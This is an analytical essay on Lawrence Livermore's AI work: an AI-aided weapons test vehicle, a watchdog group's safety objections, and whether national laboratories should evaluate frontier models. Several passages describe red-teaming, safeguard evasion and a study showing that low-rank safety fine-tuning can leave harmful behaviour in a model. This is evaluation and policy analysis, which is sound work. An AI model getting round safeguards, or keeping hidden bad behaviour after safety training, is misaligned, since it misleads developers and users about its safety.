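Berkeley Lab's *Harnessing AI for Particle Accelerator Innovation* describes more fully a third project, which is not among the ten. Livermore leads it, with four other laboratories, to speed up the design of power plants based on laser fusion and similar methods. The designers need to combine simulations, past experiments and live readings, which come in different formats. Berkeley and Oak Ridge will lead the work on a common data system. The team will then use surrogate models to build a digital twin of a plant. Here too the description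 gives no target. Success will be hard to judge for some years, because nobody has built such a plant and the team can check the twin only against experiments on parts of one.

### Aires Tide

The most visible result so far is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle, 11 feet tall, for measuring the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would undergo on its way to a target. Livermore, Sandia, Los Alamos and NNSA's Kansas City plant made it together in three steps.

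1. Design. Engineers connected AI to their simulation software. SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* gives the example of an engineer who wants to hold the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat. The AI ran simulations, compared the results and offered several designs. It helped to settle the vehicle's internal structure and the positions of its sensors and power supply. Livermore worked on the payload and the modelling, and its El Capitan supercomputer calculated heat flow and vibration. Los Alamos also supplied computing.
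2. Printing. Kansas City's operation in New Mexico printed the body from a heat-resistant nickel alloy. It printed seven pieces at once, one inside another, in less than six days.
3. Flight. In May 2026 Sandia's team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon about 32,000 feet above a US Army site in Utah. Both tests succeeded, according to NNSA (2026), and the team recovered one vehicle.

The tests showed that the team could design and print a vehicle that falls stably and returns data on shock and vibration. A drop from that height is far slower and cooler than a warhead's return through the atmosphere, so the tests did not show that the design survives the conditions it is meant to measure. Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026) calls the vehicle a concept demonstrator that is not for production. The full-size vehicle went on display in Washington.

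NNSA says Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. The speed claim looks a little high. Sandia says the work took five months instead of about two years, which is closer to five times faster, although NNSA may have compared a narrower part of the job. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from AI, since printing the pieces together saved a good deal of time and money by itself.

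NNSA presents the vehicle as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. But the work began in October 2025, a month before the order, so it would probably have gone ahead in some form anyway. The platform might still help with the next vehicle. Sandia's lead engineer told SIGNAL Media that one of the main difficulties had been sharing design files and resources between the sites.

### The objection from Tri-Valley CAREs

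Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that has long monitored Livermore, thinks speed is the wrong aim for a weapons laboratory. In *Letter to the Editor*, published on the group's website, Ziomek objects that the department talks as though faster were always better. She argues that safety there depends on time and careful human judgement.

Tri-Valley CAREs makes the argument in more detail. If a laboratory uses AI to summarise safety requirements, and the AI relies on an old record or misses a hazard, a supervisor might approve a job with the wrong protective equipment. A model that schedules experiments to save time could overlook staffing, maintenance or other work in the same building. The group also fears that weapons work will speed up while public review stays slow, and that secret data and private software will make decisions harder to challenge.

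The group supports its case by saying that about 89% of the money requested for Livermore in 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) confirm this, showing $2.837 billion for weapons activities out of $3.204 billion, or 88.6%. The tables count only DOE's money, so the share of Livermore's whole income could be lower. The weapons line also includes $579 million for laser fusion, without which the share would be about 70%. Excluding that money would understate the weapons share, though, because the fusion laser exists largely to study conditions inside nuclear weapons.

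The group infers from the figure that Livermore's AI work must also be mostly about weapons. That is reasonable for the laboratory as a whole, but not for the ten Genesis projects, which are mainly open science. The group replies that even basic research can strengthen the people, computers and facilities that weapons work relies on. This is true of research on fusion targets, but it is less obviously true of cosmology.

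Tri-Valley CAREs' worry about safety is more persuasive for some uses of AI than for others. Livermore has developed a camera system that uses AI to measure 3D-printed parts layer by layer, which adds a check and saves time. The worry is more persuasive when an AI summary replaces a person's reading of a safety document, because that removes a check. The group says DOE has described using AI to help with safety paperwork, so this danger is plausible.

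LLNL says that it emphasises "trust, validation and responsible use", and its director, Kim Budil, says the laboratory is making sure that staff deploy AI tools responsibly and securely. Livermore is also working on agents that run programs on supercomputers, and says it combines these agents with human guidance and validation and keeps experts involved in critical decisions. Tri-Valley CAREs acknowledges such commitments but wants them made specific, with rules on when staff may not use AI, independent checks of the results, records of uncertainty, and someone accountable when a recommendation turns out to be wrong. Livermore's general statements do not settle any of these points.

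## Livermore's case for testing AI at the national laboratories

Livermore also wants national laboratories to test the AI systems that companies build. These tests, called AI evaluations, examine what a system can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards work. In a briefing paper from early 2024, Livermore argued that companies had not produced effective answers on AI safety and security. Supporters of laboratory testing say the laboratories could help because they hold classified knowledge, have long experience of judging systems they cannot fully test, own very large computers and do not sell AI. The best-known tests so far, though, are those of Los Alamos and NNSA.

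### Secrets, experience and computers

Classified knowledge is a strong reason to test AI at the national laboratories when the risk involves nuclear weapons. Testing whether a chatbot would help someone build a bomb requires people who can write suitable questions and recognise correct answers, and most of them work at the weapons laboratories. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, made a broader version of this point at a discussion OpenAI hosted in June 2026. According to the transcript in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026), she said that laboratories like hers study the bad uses of AI as well as the good. She thought this would let them suggest reasonable safeguards without slowing innovation.

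The laboratories' advantage is smaller in biology. Budil said that the barrier to entry there is essentially zero, since many of the tools are commercial and nobody needs a large plant. Much of the knowledge is also public, so biologists in universities and companies can write good tests. Secrecy also makes a laboratory's findings hard to verify. If it finds that a model reveals weapons information, it cannot publish the questions or the answers, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion.

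Livermore's experience comes from judging nuclear weapons without exploding them. Each year Budil gives the government an assessment of the stockpile, and a red team reviews it for weaknesses. Some reviewers come from the other weapons laboratories. Don Haynes of Los Alamos, who helped moderate the June discussion, served on Livermore's red team for seven years. This seems a good model for AI evaluation, because the reviewers know the subject but do not work for the people they are reviewing.

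The technical methods may transfer less well. One of the two directors on the panel, apparently Thom Mason of Los Alamos, pointed out that a physics simulation starts from a model of the underlying processes, so scientists have some idea of how it reaches an answer. They have a poor understanding of how AI reaches one, which he thought made checking against reality even more important. That poor understanding also makes checking harder. A weapons scientist can test a component, compare the result with the simulation and estimate what the difference means for the whole weapon. Nobody has an equally good way to predict a chatbot's next answer from its answers to a thousand other questions, especially if the person asking is trying to get round its safeguards. Companies also release new models every few months, whereas weapons designs stay in service for decades.

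Budil said the laboratories had trained their staff to be deliberate and conservative, for good reasons, but that this was "not really fit for purpose" now. She was talking about how fast her laboratory adopts AI, not about testing it for other people. Still, that caution is much of what would make a weapons laboratory a credible tester, and the laboratory may find it hard to keep caution in one part of the organisation while discouraging it in another.

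Computing is probably the weakest reason for testing AI at the national laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) lists it, along with data and staff, among the things that make DOE suited to evaluating AI. But testing a finished model usually takes far less computing than training one, and a university or small company can rent what it needs. The laboratories' main advantage is that they can run a model on their own machines, where staff should be able to ask sensitive questions without sending them to the company that made it. According to OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*, the company agreed in January 2025 to put its latest reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by that laboratory, Livermore and Sandia.

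### What Livermore did, and what others did

On 17 and 18 January 2024 Livermore's Center for Global Security Research held a workshop on AI. More than 50 people attended, including policy, military, academic and technical people, according to *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024). They discussed AI's national security applications, military usefulness and effect on economic competitiveness. These subjects are much broader than safety testing, which may also have come up.

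By then, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given DOE's laboratories a formal role in evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In July 2024, Los Alamos announced an experiment with OpenAI to test whether GPT-4o, then the company's newest model, could help people with practical laboratory biology. Los Alamos linked the study to the order.

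In earlier written tests, the researchers had found that GPT-4 gave mild help with information that could lead to a biological threat. The new experiment would have experts carry out standard laboratory tasks, using safe materials in place of dangerous ones, with a model that could also work with images and speech. The team planned to measure "uplift", the model's improvement to the experts' accuracy and to the share of the task they completed. This is much closer than a written test to the misuse people fear, though skill at a harmless protocol is only a proxy for skill at a harmful one.

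NNSA worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on a classifier for nuclear risk. A classifier sorts text into categories, so a company could use one to flag worrying conversations without holding the secrets needed to judge them. Anthropic lists the classifier and the introduction of Claude at Livermore as separate past projects with DOE, and mentions Livermore only in the second. Livermore staff may have contributed to the classifier, since NNSA sponsors the laboratory, but the list is no reason to credit the laboratory with it.

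Livermore belongs to a federal taskforce that tests AI for national security risks. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, formed the taskforce, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), in November 2024. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists Livermore among ten national laboratories in the taskforce, alongside defence, homeland security and health agencies. The members were to develop new evaluation methods, assess national security risks together and carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure.

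The announcement does not assign any of this work to particular laboratories. More than half of DOE's 17 laboratories joined, so membership alone is weak evidence of how much Livermore contributed. The taskforce outlasted the administration that created it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, updated in May 2026, adds that the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and that more than 10 agencies now take part. It gives no test results.

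Livermore's researchers have also published academic work on AI safety. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) describes a paper by Bhavya Kailkhura and colleagues from universities and elsewhere on low-rank adaptation, a popular and efficient way to adjust a large language model by training only a small number of parameters. A developer might use it to make a model less biased or abusive. The researchers found that the adjusted model can keep some of the bad behaviour, because the technique has a limited ability to capture changes in the data. The developer might then wrongly think the model was safe.

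The finding that this safeguard can fail is useful, and the paper reporting it won a best paper award at a workshop in March 2025. It shows that Livermore has people who can find such problems. But they worked with university colleagues on openly published research, so the paper is weak evidence that the work needs a weapons laboratory.

### The AI Jam Session

On 28 February 2025 scientists at nine national laboratories spent the day trying out commercial AI models on their own research problems at the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session. OpenAI organised the event with the laboratories and credits Rick Stevens of Argonne with anchoring it. Livermore says more than 1,400 people took part, including over 300 of its own staff, while OpenAI puts the total at about 1,500. Livermore's Brian Spears said he wanted staff to learn what they could do with the models and what they "can't yet do with them".

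Argonne National Laboratory (2025) required people attending there to know their field well, have used such models before, and arrive with questions prepared. They could work in teams of up to three. They could not use confidential or sensitive information, and they had to share the models' outputs for evaluation and training. OpenAI ran two webinars beforehand on how to phrase the questions.

The session tested whether the models were useful to scientists, on tasks such as writing code, analysing data, doing mathematics and planning experiments. It did not test whether a model would help someone make a weapon or whether a determined user could get past its safeguards. The ban on sensitive information was sensible, but it excluded the problems where the laboratories' secret knowledge would matter most.

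OpenAI's published summary reports more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts but gives no scores. In September 2025, *EAIRA*, a set of slides from Argonne (Cappello, 2025), gave partial results covering more than 2,800 problems and 15,000 assessed responses. These totals may be lower because scientists chose whether to contribute their material. Three OpenAI models account for about three-quarters of the recorded uses, and Anthropic's models for about 6%.

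Cappello's team had another AI model grade the responses for various scientific skills. The average was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 8.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. These two results do not fit together well. If the bottom of each scale counts as 0% and the top as 100%, then

(2.8 − 1) ÷ 4 = 45%, and (8.1 − 1) ÷ 9 ≈ 79%.

The models look mediocre on one scale and good on the other. On the five-point scale, the result held up when the team replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with o1. But both judges came from OpenAI, whose models had produced most of the responses, so they may have had the same blind spots. Cappello concluded that this kind of evaluation was only beginning and that researchers needed to better understand what to score. He gave no separate results for Livermore.

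Cappello had more confidence in a slower method. In five smaller experiments, a scientist and an AI specialist worked on an unpublished problem for about six hours, recorded every exchange and assessed the answers themselves. Cappello called this the best way to judge a model's value to science, but said it does not scale and researchers have to repeat it as models improve. The Los Alamos biology experiment would have the same problem. A laboratory could easily spend months on a careful test and publish the result after the model's developer had replaced it.

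### Testing companies that Livermore buys from

Livermore became a large AI customer in 2025, though it does not sell AI itself. In July, Anthropic announced that the laboratory was extending Claude to its entire staff of about 10,000. Livermore had already run a pilot and, according to FedScoop, held an event in March where thousands of its scientists could learn about the technology. Livermore researchers also visited OpenAI in October 2024, and OpenAI staff came to see the laboratory's fusion laser that December.

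A laboratory that tests a product it also relies on has good reason to want the faults found, but it also has reasons to stay on good terms with the supplier. Its staff have built the product into their work and would like early access to the next version. A damaging evaluation might put some of that at risk, or people might worry that it would.

Budil wants the laboratories and the frontier AI companies to work more closely together. She described the companies as peers, more like academic partners than suppliers, and said people should be able to move between them and the laboratories. She welcomed the fact that some of those in the room had already gone from a laboratory to a company. She called the current model "just dumb in this environment", complaining that the laboratories spend all their time worrying about conflicts of interest and who gets what.

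Budil has a point about research. The old rules were written for a laboratory that was either buying a service or handing over its own technology, not for two groups of scientists working on the same problem. Testing is different, because outsiders need to know that the examiner does not hope to work for the company. Budil was speaking about partnerships in general and did not propose dropping the rules for evaluations. If Livermore wants to both collaborate with companies and test their models, it would help if the people testing a company's models had no part in buying from it or collaborating with it.

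The department had offered itself to regulators as a "trusted neutral party", but it now has a similar problem because it runs the Genesis Mission with the companies' help and wants AI to succeed quickly.

Even so, the present arrangement may be worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. "Entirely" seems too strong, given the federal work described above. But a vendor that needs a company's next contract is less independent than a government laboratory, whose budget does not depend on the company.

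### The security of the partnerships

Working closely with AI companies could also make both the laboratories and the companies easier to attack. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, written by Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Washington think tank, covers Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Wentz accepts that the partnerships could strengthen defence research, but he worries that every new partner or cloud connection gives an intruder another way in, and that an attacker could take valuable data from a company without breaking into the laboratory.

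Wentz also describes how a theft could turn into a more serious crisis. The weapons systems are on isolated networks, but much of the supporting research is not. If a foreign group broke into one of these less protected systems to steal a commercial AI model, American officials might think it was spying on nuclear weapons work and retaliate more strongly than they would against an ordinary theft. Wentz thinks this danger could deter some attackers but also raises the risk of escalation if an attack happens anyway. The argument is plausible, though he gives no example of this happening.

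Wentz wants strict identity checks for anyone using shared laboratory data, with the most sensitive material kept inside the laboratories. Livermore's arrangements with Anthropic partly met this aim. FedScoop reported that the laboratory would get a version of Claude for more sensitive unclassified data once that version had passed the government's FedRAMP High security review. These arrangements mainly protect the laboratory's information, but safety testing would also create a risk for the company, because testers would sometimes need access to a model before its release, and Wentz regards unreleased models as high-value targets.

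### The proposals of 2026

Livermore did not make the case for testing AI at the national laboratories in *AI in Eight Pages*, a primer for California's lawmakers with 2026 on its cover. In it, Giera, Gonzales and Donnison (2025) list ten ways that AI goes wrong, including adversarial attacks, such as altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit. They suggest developing ways to understand a model's capabilities before deployment, and say that third-party risk assessments can support accountability. But they mention national laboratories only as one kind of institution working on AI's technical failures, and do not propose that the laboratories carry out the assessments.

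The primer also describes SB 53, a California measure that requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols, but does not urge lawmakers to go further. Livermore's *LLNL, CFCE and Livermore Lab Foundation release AI primer for state lawmakers* states that the primer advocates no specific legislation or agency action, as one would expect from a federal laboratory. A foundation that supports Livermore funded the project. A non-profit affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce also backed it, which may have been another reason for caution.

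The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the text was still unreleased. Outsiders therefore could not tell what part, if any, the laboratories would play.

An executive order from June 2026 also set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider would catch a mistake. It proposes that the Department of Defense choose federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they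 do not depend on AI developers for money.

The proposal does not exclude Livermore, which is a centre of this type, but the Federation's four examples are a MITRE centre, part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Federation argues that the plan would be affordable partly because all four already have contracts with the Department of Defense. Livermore answers to DOE, though it could perhaps take part through an agreement between the two departments. Its knowledge of nuclear weapons would be less useful in a test of cyberattacks. Livermore would probably meet the Federation's standard of independence, but that standard concerns who pays the assessor and would not cover a conflict of interest created by buying the developer's products.

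*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document in circulation by November, proposes a different role for the laboratories that avoids much of this conflict. DOE's laboratories would work with NIST and the security and health agencies on a public scale of AI hazards, modelled partly on DOE's classification of nuclear hazards. Each level would require specific safeguards, and a separate team of federal examiners based inside the companies would check them. The document does not name Livermore, but under this plan Livermore's scientists could help define what makes a model dangerous, while people with no ties to the company would decide whether its safeguards were good enough.
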